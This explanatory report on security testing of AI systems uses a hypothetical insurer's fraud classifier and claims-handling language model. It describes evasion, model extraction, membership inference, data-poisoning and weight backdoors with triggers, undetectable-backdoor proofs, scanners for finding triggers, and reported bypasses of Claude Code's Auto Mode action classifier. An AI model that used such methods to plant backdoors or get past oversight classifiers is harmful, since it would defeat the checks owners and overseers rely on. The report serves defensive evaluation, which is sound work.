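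Evasion requires control of one's own input, and feedback makes it easier. An ordinary penetration test would probably miss it, since the classifier accepts a claim and returns a score as it should. A code reviewer can't see where the classifier separates honest claims from fraudulent ones, but can find out what an outsider learns from each attempt. For example, a web page that shows claimants their exact fraud score helps a fraudster far more than a yes-or-no letter three weeks later.

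The usual accuracy test doesn't help either, because its fraudulent claims come from people who were not trying to beat this particular classifier. The insurer needs a separate test. Testers could start with 200 fraudulent claims that the classifier catches and change only what a claimant controls, such as the wording, the photographs and the date of filing, while keeping each claim fraudulent and worth the same amount. They would then report how many claims got through after one attempt, after ten and after a hundred, and what feedback the testers had. If 4 of the 200 pass at the first attempt and 120 after a hundred, the insurer should worry more about how many attempts it allows than about the classifier's accuracy.

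### Model extraction and membership inference

Model extraction also works through ordinary requests. Suppose the insurer shows brokers a fraud score for each draft claim they submit. A dishonest broker could submit thousands of invented drafts and use the scores to train a copy of the model. Each request would come from a valid account and get a correct answer.

A penetration tester might notice that the page has no limit on requests, or a code reviewer that the program counts requests by account even though one firm can open twenty accounts. A reviewer can also ask why brokers need a score to four decimal places. These findings are useful, but they don't show how accurately a broker could copy the model within whatever limit applies.

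To measure that, testers use an ordinary broker's account, stay within its limits, train a copy, and compare it with the original on new claims. If the classifier flags 5% of claims, a worthless copy that flags nothing will agree with it 95% of the time, so the testers should report how many of the flagged claims the copy also flags and how many others it flags by mistake. Better still, they can rehearse evasion attacks on the copy and count how many work on the original, because successful evasion is the harm the insurer would suffer.

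Membership inference is possible because models often fit their training records more closely than new ones. An attacker who already knows the details of a claim submits them and looks for an unusually confident answer, which suggests that the claim was in the training data. The insurer retrains its classifier every month, so an attacker could also submit the same claim before and after retraining and look for a jump in the score.

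Ordinary penetration testing and code review are both unlikely to reveal this leak, because the attacker never touches the database and the code returns only a score. Rounding or hiding the score makes the attack harder but may not stop it. Nasr and colleagues report that later attacks broke defences against membership inference, and one of the attacks they cite uses only the model's final decisions.

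The insurer can test for the leak because it knows which claims were in the training data. Testers take, say, 1,000 of those claims and 1,000 similar claims that were not used in training, and try to tell them apart. Guessing would be right half the time. Suppose the attack flags 61 claims as training data and is right about 60 of them. Those 60 claims are exposed, even though the attack's overall accuracy is only (60 + 999) / 2,000, or about 53%. The report should therefore state how many training claims the attack identifies while wrongly flagging almost no others, as well as its overall accuracy.

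### Resource exhaustion

Attackers can also make a system slow or expensive to run with inputs it is supposed to accept. A language model does more work for a long document than for a short one, and an agent may call itself and its tools repeatedly in response to a single request. OWASP calls this "unbounded consumption" in its list of the ten main risks for language-model applications. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that it rose from tenth to sixth place in the August 2026 edition. The category also includes model cloning, because cloning too depends on the owner allowing too many requests.

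Penetration testers will usually notice if there is no limit on requests. But they are often told not to overload a live system, and a limit on requests does not limit the work each request causes. If a normal letter leads to three calls to the model and a letter that refers to dozens of earlier claims leads to 150, then 200 such letters lead to as many calls as 10,000 normal ones. A code reviewer can look for a maximum number of steps per letter and a daily spending limit.

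Testers also run a copy of the system with a fixed budget and search for the most expensive letter to process that the system will accept. They report its cost as a multiple of a normal letter's and describe what happens when the budget runs out. If processing then stops for all claims, an attacker can use the spending limit to shut down the service.

### Few incidents, many demonstrations

An owner with a limited budget may object that these attacks mostly come from researchers, while real intruders exploit stolen passwords and old software. The public record partly supports this. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list, but OWASP acknowledged that prompt injection would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone. Leaks of sensitive information, in second place, ranked about as high with practitioners as in the incident data. But OWASP was comparing risks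 of language-model applications with one another, so its count doesn't show what share of all breaches starts with an ordinary flaw.

Searches of the web have also found few attacks. In *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, Andrews (2026) examined 217 million web responses and found 30 injection attempts in their headers, the technical details that a website sends along with a page. That is about one attempt per seven million responses. Andrews writes for Signals Corps, a company that sells protection for AI agents and so has no obvious reason to understate the danger. But headers are an odd place to hide an attack, and no search of the public web would find a hostile letter to an insurer or an email like the one in EchoLeak.

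OWASP explains the low count by saying that teams work hard against injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried. Poor detection is a better explanation. A successful injection leaves only a record of a permitted program taking a permitted action, with nothing like the login from an unusual place that can reveal a stolen password. Most of the successful attacks in the competition left no trace in the agent's final answer. An insurer that paid a false claim because of an injection would probably record it as fraud or as a mistake by the model, if it noticed.

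Researchers have demonstrated many of these attacks. *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, August 2025) lists flaws in ten AI products, all published by one researcher, Johann Rehberger, within about two weeks. *AI agent security* (Constantin, July 2026) describes four research teams that each broke AI agents in a different way within ten days. Criminals have begun to try as well. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

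The past is also a weak guide because agents can now do more. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list. The ranking reflects practitioners' opinions, not a count of losses, but the reasoning behind it is sound. If the insurer's model only summarised letters, a successful injection would produce a misleading summary, which a claims handler might spot. If the model can trigger payments, the same injection costs the insurer money before anyone reads the letter.

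The insurer can therefore decide what to test without settling the general dispute. If a model reads text from strangers and can pay, delete or disclose something without a person's approval, it needs an injection test, even if few incidents have been made public. If it can do none of these things, the money is probably better spent on passwords and updates first. The fraud classifier needs an evasion test in either case, because people were already trying to deceive insurers before insurers used models.

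The insurer can also collect its own evidence. David C advises owners to log the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls, and to investigate failed calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get an injection right. The insurer could search its stored letters for text addressed to a machine and run any it finds through a copy of the system. Letters from before it introduced the model will contain little such text, since nobody had a reason to write it, so the insurer should repeat the search every few months.

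## Weaknesses planted in training data or model weights

Prompt injection and evasion target a model after training. An attacker who can influence training can plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until an input contains the right trigger.

Suppose fraudsters file 300 small, genuine claims with the insurer over a year, and every claim contains the same odd phrase. The insurer correctly records them all as honest. At the next retraining, the fraud classifier may learn to associate the phrase with honesty, and the fraudsters can then use it in a large false claim. The training code has worked as intended, since it is meant to find patterns in past claims. The fraudsters didn't have to break in, so the attack could succeed against a system that penetration testers had failed to breach. An accuracy test won't reveal the backdoor unless some of the false claims in the test data happen to contain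 the phrase.

A dishonest supplier or employee can also plant a backdoor by altering the weights directly. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes this from malware in a model file, which runs when someone loads the file. A backdoor consists of ordinary weights, so it can be stored even in a file format that excludes code.

A backdoored model can perform almost as well as a clean one. In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), the triggers for leaking data worked more than 94% of the time, while the models' scores on a general conversation test fell by less than 1%. Triggers of two or three words were set off by accident in at most 0.3% of ordinary queries.

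### The 250-document experiment

Language models learn from web text, which anyone can publish. Earlier studies measured poisoned text as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that large models were safer because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

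The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, so the largest had over 20 times as much as the smallest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's text. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

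Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. The model was meant to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. To test this, the researchers added the trigger to 300 passages and measured the rise in the output's perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 already meant clearly damaged text. Perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work reliably at any size with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text.

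The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the training data in two smaller experiments. In one, the trigger made a model switch from English to German. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference in that experiment.

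The experiment is weaker evidence about subtle backdoors, because gibberish is easy to measure and easy for users to notice. Souly and colleagues did not test agents that take a harmful action only in a particular situation, or whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers found it harder to plant backdoors that produce insecure code or bypass safeguards. It also considers getting documents into the training data a bigger obstacle for attackers than writing enough of them. The figure of 250 does not apply to the fraud classifier, which learns a different task from different data.

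An approver should be wary of percentages, because a supplier who has vetted 99.9% of ten million training documents has still left 10,000 unvetted. Filtering the data for suspicious phrases may not be enough either. Souly and colleagues cite work by Bouaziz and colleagues in which a model learned a response to a prompt that never appeared in its training data.

### The undetectability theorem

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases even a thorough examination of the finished model cannot rule out a planted weakness. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. The key lets the company work out a tiny change to any application, for instance in the last digits of the amount requested, that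 reverses the decision.

Formally, the company has two algorithms. One produces a backdoored classifier and a key, and the other uses the key to change any input very slightly so that the classifier reverses its decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient examiner can tell this classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the examiner's computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The definition therefore rules out detection even by efficient tests that nobody has invented yet.

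The theorem has two parts, which differ in what the examiner may do.

With query access, the examiner can submit inputs and see the answers but cannot look inside the classifier. Here the result applies to any classifier, assuming that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and they underlie much of modern cryptography. The company adds a check that treats one part of the input as a message and another as a digital signature. If the signature is valid, the check determines the output. Only someone with the signing key can produce a valid signature, so an examiner cannot find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original.

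An examiner who could also read the weights might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. The examiner would then know that there was a backdoor but still couldn't trigger it. Even with a collection of triggered inputs, no one could make a new one without the key.

With access to the weights, the examiner sees the complete classifier and its training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectability here for only two kinds of network, both with a single hidden layer. One uses random Fourier features and has this form:

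h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

An honest trainer draws gᵢ and bᵢ at random and learns only the weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws them from another distribution, which looks random but contains a regular pattern along a secret direction. Adding the key to an input x reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the sign of the sum and so the decision. Anyone who could tell the two distributions apart could also solve lattice problems that cryptographers believe are hard and rely on for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. The other network uses random ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. Its proof assumes that it is hard to solve sparse PCA, the problem of finding a faint pattern in a few dimensions of very noisy data.

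In these constructions, the trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so even a perfect review of the code and data could miss the backdoor. But the proof does not cover deep networks whose layers all learn from data, such as the insurer's language model.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can add a layer to any network so that the network gives the same answers but does not change at all under gradient descent, the usual training method.

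### Later proofs and defences

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out a weakness in the lattice-based construction. Someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that work even better than those the key provides, so the backdoor, though hidden, gives its owner no special power.

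Their own construction avoids this problem and covers a class of deep networks. The first layer must compress the input with fixed random numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The trainer, who holds a key, can then take any input and find a different one that gets almost the same output. Nobody without the key can do this efficiently. Even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely distinguish the weights from those of an honestly trained network. But these layer requirements exclude most models an approver is likely to see.

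In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) came closer to practice by planting backdoors in trained image classifiers of common types. On one standard dataset, the triggers worked more than 93% of the time. Across all datasets, three existing detectors did little better than chance, with an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing. The proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean one with random noise added. An owner who had the original file could therefore see that the weights had changed, but not whether the change was harmless. Such an owner might also notice the drop in accuracy, which was 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

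These constructions require control over the weights or the random numbers. The fraudsters with their odd phrase control only some of the training data, and Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such attackers are much more limited. The proof assumes that the secret rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If the model can learn this rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way. Kaneko's experiments with four language models agreed with the proof.

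However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and do not trigger the backdoor. An investigator may have some after an attack, but an approver usually has none before the system goes into use. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not by itself provide these examples.

A model's owner can sometimes disarm a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, which can cancel the effect of a small trigger. This fails if the attacker's change is larger than the owner expected. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later proved that some backdoors can be removed using queries alone, but only if the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns, which may not be true of insurance fraud.

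### Backdoors in the architecture

A model's architecture determines which operations it performs and how their results flow from one to the next. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) describes backdoors built into the architecture using only common components. These backdoors survived retraining from scratch on a new dataset. If the insurer copied such an architecture, it could train the fraud classifier on claims data that no one had tampered with and still get a backdoor.

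To survive retraining, an architectural backdoor must work whatever weights the model learns. An attacker could, for example, add a branch that reacts to a pattern in the input and influences the output without passing through the trained layers. A reviewer can look for such a branch. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* argues that the conditions such a backdoor must meet make detection possible.

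A reviewer is more likely to notice an architectural backdoor when the application's code defines a small model, because they can follow every path from input to output and ask what each is for. This is much harder in an exported graph with thousands of operations. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, warns that tools which design architectures automatically make backdoors harder to spot, because their designs are complex and may have no obvious rationale. The insurer should therefore generate the exported graph itself from reviewed code, or compare the supplier's graph with one produced that way. Comparing only the weights would miss an added branch that contains no weights.

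### Evidence about the supply chain

Because examining a finished model has limits, the approver also needs evidence of how the model was made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, recommends that organisations combine careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use.

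Data provenance is a record of where each training example came from, who labelled it and who changed it later. The insurer's record would include the employee who marked a claim as honest and the exact set of claims used for each retraining. If investigators discover a fraud ring, the insurer can find the ring's claims and retrain the model without them. But the fraudsters' 300 small claims would have flawless records, because the claims were genuine. The insurer could make the attack harder by limiting how many claims from connected customers enter one training set.

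A digital signature on a model file lets the insurer confirm that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that it has not changed since. This protects against someone replacing the file on a download site, but not against a supplier who signs a model that they deliberately backdoored or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

In reproducible training, the supplier provides the data, code, settings and random seeds, and someone else repeats the training and compares the weights. If the weights match, the supplier cannot have edited them after training. An exact match takes careful preparation, because computers that share the work may add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results. Repeating the training also reproduces any backdoor that comes from the data or the architecture, so a match does not rule out these backdoors.

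The starting random numbers need special attention because of the theorem. If the supplier chooses them, repeating the training run could recreate a backdoor hidden in them. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove they were drawn properly, or that several servers generate them jointly. The insurer could easily supply the random numbers for its fraud classifier, which is small enough to train twice. It could not realistically repeat the training of a large language model that it rents.

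### Searches for triggers

For a model built outside the organization, the approver may have little evidence except the results of a search for backdoors. Search methods differ mainly in how much access they need.

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs the model's files but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Because language models tend to memorise training data, the scanner first gets the model to reproduce fragments of that data, which may include poisoned examples. It then tests parts of these fragments as possible triggers, looking for signs that the model concentrates on them regardless of the rest of the prompt and that its answer becomes unusually predictable. An approximate trigger is often enough, because many backdoors also respond to incomplete versions of the real one.

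*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and calculates how strongly the difference affects each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares the results with the same calculation for several clean fine-tuned models, because any fine-tuning affects some words more than others. A word or fragment that stands out may be part of the trigger.

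Someone with only query access can try feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, hoping it will happen to produce its own backdoor trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested this on six models. The scanner results come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

| Search | Access needed | Backdoors found | False alarms |
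|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious answer | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar's comparison of weights | Model files, the original model and clean fine-tuned models | Part of the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary cases | 0 of 6 clean models; 2 of 6 without a correction for differences in training |
| Feeding answers back as prompts | Queries | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

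The false-alarm figures come from only a few models. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still scan 13 clean models without a false alarm about a quarter of the time. The scanner also performs worse when the malicious answer varies. For backdoors that make a model write insecure code, it reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

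Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs of memorised poison when they tested the scanner on their own backdoor. Their method trains a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still differ. One of their backdoors responded to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and related prompts stood out too, so a person reading the list could guess the subject. The method scored between 0.3 and 0.8 for eight backdoored models on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured how well the ten highest-ranked groups of prompts pointed to the backdoor, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, and an owner whose prompts were all unrelated to the trigger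 might see nothing unusual.

Attackers who know the search method can also prepare for it. Khilar built two such attackers, and the comparison of weights found none of their backdoors. One attacker penalised the suspicious pattern during training, without reducing the backdoor's success or the model's accuracy. The models were also small, with at most a few hundred million parameters in the main tests. Correctly detecting a backdoor does not lead directly to a repair either. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

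Backdoors that sometimes fail may be harder to detect. In one TrojAI test of language models, the best detectors from four teams perfectly separated clean models from those whose backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. In an earlier test on question-answering models, detection was only slightly worse for less reliable backdoors. Such backdoors still matter because a fraudster whose trigger works one time in three could profit by filing several claims.

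Reese and colleagues also found "natural Trojans" in clean models, which had learned misleading shortcuts such as associating cows with grass. These shortcuts can cause false alarms, but an attacker could exploit some of them in the same way as a planted trigger. The insurer should therefore investigate an alarm even if it trusts the supplier.

A 2026 contest shows how hard it can be to find a backdoor's trigger in a large model. The trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three language models with 671 billion parameters each and gave participants the complete weights, according to zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*. Tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that three people fully solved one model and nobody fully solved the other two. The participants knew that every model had a backdoor, whereas an approver does not know whether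 a model has one. About 15 people solved a much smaller practice model. Its trigger was the first 15 digits of pi, but just mentioning pi often activated the backdoor.

### No backdoor found, or a controlled supply chain

An approver needs to know whether the evidence supports the claim "we found no backdoor" or the claim "we controlled the supply chain". The first describes a search of a particular file, and its strength depends on the search method, the types of trigger that method can find, and its error rates on comparable models. A clean result from Microsoft's scanner would provide little evidence about the fraud classifier, because the scanner works only on language models.

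The second claim describes who could influence the model. For the fraud classifier, the insurer might show that it wrote the architecture, chose the random numbers, recorded every change to the claims data and repeated the training. This would rule out many ways of planting a backdoor, including some that no efficient search could detect. It would not rule out the fraudsters' odd phrase, which entered the data through claims that the insurer has to let customers submit. The insurer should therefore also search the training claims for unusual phrases that are common among connected customers, and test whether adding such phrases to known false claims makes the classifier pass those claims.

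The insurer can make neither claim about the rented language model with much confidence. A supplier's signature at most identifies who is responsible for the model, and the insurer may have no access to the weights. A low limit in the payment function would still cap the loss from a hidden trigger, as it does for prompt injection.

If a search finds a backdoor, the insurer should replace the model, because Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem. The insurer can retrain the fraud classifier on an earlier, trusted set of claims, but someone should check the architecture first, because a backdoor there would survive retraining.

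## What a test without findings shows

Penetration tests, code reviews and searches for backdoors often end without a finding. Suppose the insurer's two testers send 400 letters with hidden instructions over ten days, and the language model never triggers a payment it should refuse. The approver can conclude that such letters rarely work only by relying on premises that this result cannot confirm.

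The testers must have used attacks like those a real attacker would send. They must have sent enough letters, because 400 will probably not reveal a weakness that appears once in 10,000. They must have tested the system the insurer will actually run, with the same weights, prompt and payment function. Each letter must also have been an independent trial, not a rewording of one that had already failed. If any of these premises is false, the model may be much easier to manipulate than the result suggests.

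### The bound for zero successes

Capture-recapture gives no estimate when two testers both find nothing, but the testers can still bound how often one kind of attack succeeds. Suppose each letter has the same chance p of triggering a payment, and no letter affects the outcome of another. Each letter fails with probability 1 − p, so n letters all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p were 1%, all 400 letters would fail only about 1.8% of the time, so a clean result would be surprising. If p were 0.1%, they would all fail 67% of the time. The 95% bound is the largest p at which a clean result would still occur at least 5% of the time:

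(1 − p)ⁿ ≥ 0.05, so p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 400 letters, the bound is 0.75%, or about one letter in 134. The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" when nobody in a drug trial has a particular side effect.

The 95% means that if p were above 0.75%, a test of this size would have less than a 5% chance of producing no findings. It does not mean that p has a 95% probability of being below 0.75%, because that probability would also depend on what the approver had reason to believe before the test.

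Detecting rare failures requires much larger tests. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if a system fails 1% of the time, a test needs 299 independent trials to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%. It needs about 3,000 trials for a failure rate of 0.1% and about 30,000 for 0.01%. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so it can rule out frequent failures but not rare ones.

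### Seventy-two scenarios, ten runs each

In Auto Mode, a setting of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user does not have to approve each one. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), the company commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios, which Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in Auto Mode.

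If the 720 runs are independent, the bound is 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario share the same task and attack. If those ten runs always have the same outcome, there are effectively only 72 trials, and the bound is 4.1%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes. Kaur recommends a correction from survey statistics that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of runs per scenario, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always agree.

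| Correlation between runs (ρ) | Equivalent independent trials | 95% bound on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 379 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

The two middle rows are approximations. Even 4.1% may be too low, because some of the 72 scenarios may resemble one another.

A clean result can't show which row applies, because all 720 outcomes are the same. Trajectory Labs also ran the scenarios against OpenAI's Codex in a similar mode, and 42 of 720 attempts (5.83%) succeeded. The runs largely repeat one another if those successes came from five scenarios, but are closer to independent if they came from 42. An approver should ask for this breakdown, although the correlation between runs may differ from one product to another.

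The successes against Codex also show that the attacks could work on a current product. But the attacks were tuned to Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and not to Auto Mode. The newer Claude models resisted nearly all of them even without Auto Mode, with an average attack success rate of 0.09%, so the test shows little about how much protection Auto Mode adds. Apollo Research separately tested Auto Mode's classifier with attacks designed to make it fail. The classifier missed 7% of them, down from 12% before Anthropic improved it. Anthropic reports both 0.00% and 7% for the same feature, based on different attacks and ways of measuring.

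Neither the 0.4% bound nor the 4.1% bound covers attacks outside the set. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) success rates of 60 to 80% against Auto Mode in a small sample of five runs for each of three variants.

Chance cannot explain such a large gap, even with only 15 runs. In *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*, Cornelißen (2026) considers both figures correct, because Rehberger's attack was not among the 72 scenarios. Willison (2026) agrees with a reader who objected that the attack was not a classic prompt injection. If so, even a much larger collection of ordinary injections might not have included a similar attack.

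If no attack in a test sample succeeds, that result puts an upper bound on the average success rate only for the collection of attacks the testers sampled from. Attackers can use anything that works, including attacks outside that collection. A type of attack missing from the collection could have any success rate, up to 100%.

Rehberger reported his findings to Anthropic. According to his paraphrase, reported in The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the company replied that Auto Mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. An approver who had read the 0.00% figure as a guarantee would have relied on Auto Mode for security that Anthropic does not promise.

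### Small rates and many attempts

An attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.5%, an attacker has a 5% chance of at least one success in 10 attempts, 22% in 50 and 63% in 200. An insurer that receives 200 letters containing the attack each year will therefore probably pay at least one of them.

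When n test attempts all fail, an attacker who also makes n attempts could still have up to a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, because at the 95% bound there is only a 5% chance that n attempts all fail. The insurer's 400 failed letters therefore can't rule out a 95% chance that a fraud ring sending 400 letters of its own would get one through. To show with 95% confidence that an attacker making 200 attempts has less than a 5% chance of succeeding, testers would need about 11,700 independent attempts without a success, or about 58 for each of the attacker's. Limiting how many letters a claimant can send before a person reads them would be much cheaper for the insurer.

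The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but an average success rate doesn't show whether they are. A rate of 0.5% could mean that every letter works one time in 200, or that one wording in 200 always works and the others never do. In the second case, a claimant who keeps resending a failed letter will never succeed, but anyone who learns the right wording needs only one attempt. Testers should therefore report how often each attack succeeded as well as the average.

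### Thousands of attacks, few techniques

Developers often use automated attackers to collect successful injections, then train their agent to resist them. A large collection looks like evidence of a thorough search. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on a large collection also makes the agent safer.

Researchers ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against the small language model Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded at least once on 69% of the tasks, for a total of 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33%, for a total of 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of Qwen3-4B on each set of attacks and tested both copies with three kinds of attack that neither had been trained on. Under the most successful kind, the copy trained on PISmith's larger set failed on 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy failed on 11.

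The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of four comparisons. However, three of the four used a different model or training method from the remaining one, and in those three the collections' results differed by only one or two tasks, once in favour of the larger collection. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them when the model was undefended.

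The evidence about why this happened is more useful to an approver. Both tools reward variety, but they measure it by differences in wording or similar features of the text. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. He and colleagues instead had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, and grouped these descriptions into basic techniques. They then scored, from 0 to 1, how well the techniques collected so far explained a set of unseen attacks.

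For Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's score stopped rising after the second of nine checkpoints, even though the tool kept finding successful attacks. The researchers' own tool, which earns a reward for new techniques, reached about 0.60. The exact values matter less than the early plateau, because a language model assigned the scores and the unseen attacks all came from one family.

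Near-identical attacks also weaken a clean result. Suppose the insurer's 400 letters use only eight techniques, with 50 wordings of each. If all wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the testers have in effect run only eight trials, and the bound rises from 0.75% to 31%. Even this figure applies only if the eight techniques are a fair sample of those an attacker might use, and nobody can know whether they are.

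Testers should group attacks by how they work before counting them. They can then report how many techniques they tried, how many times they tried each, and when they last found a new one. "Eight techniques, none new since the second day" describes the search better than "400 letters". The lack of new techniques could mean that the testers had run out of ideas or that little was left to find, so the approver should ask whether another team with different methods also stopped finding new ones.

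### When a clean result is informative

A clean result is strong evidence if a serious weakness would probably have led to a finding. Kaur shows how much this depends on the failure rates being compared. Suppose an approver considers failure rates of 1% and 0.5% equally likely. After 520 independent attempts without a failure, the odds are about 14 to 1 in favour of the lower rate. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result gives odds of only 1.3 to 1.

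Clean results are also useful for narrow claims. If an attack succeeded in 30 of 100 runs before a repair and in none of 100 afterwards, the repair almost certainly made that attack less effective.

Testers can sometimes learn more from what happened during the search. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) gives the example of a program that survives 300 hours of fuzzing, and concludes that it is unclear what to believe about its remaining flaws. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) offers a partial answer. A fuzzer can record which path each input takes through the program, and the number of paths taken only once suggests how many have not been taken at all. Dividing the number of paths taken only once by the number of inputs gives an estimate of the chance that the next input will take a new path.

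Böhme ran a fuzzer on a library that opens images. After 12 hours, it had tried 63.6 million inputs and seen 447 paths only once, which gives an estimated chance of about 7 in a million that the next input would take a new path. After 24 hours, the chance was about 8 in 10 million. The fuzzer had found no crash and was also running out of new behaviour to explore. The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate and flaws that it can detect. The insurer could ask for this estimate when testers fuzz the software that opens claimants' attachments. It would be harder to calculate for the language model, since someone would first have to decide which of its answers count as the same behaviour.

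An approver also needs to know how hard the testers looked. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. The insurer's approver can ask how many hours the testers worked, what access they had, which techniques they tried, and how they would have recognised a success. One tester who found nothing in two days without seeing the system prompt has shown much less than four testers who found nothing in six weeks with full access.

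A clean result is more convincing when the attackers adapted, because many defences that stopped fixed attacks have failed against adaptive ones. The difference between the two kinds of attack was smaller for the agents that He and colleagues trained with their own tool. Zorz reports that fixed attacks on these agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, while attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks.

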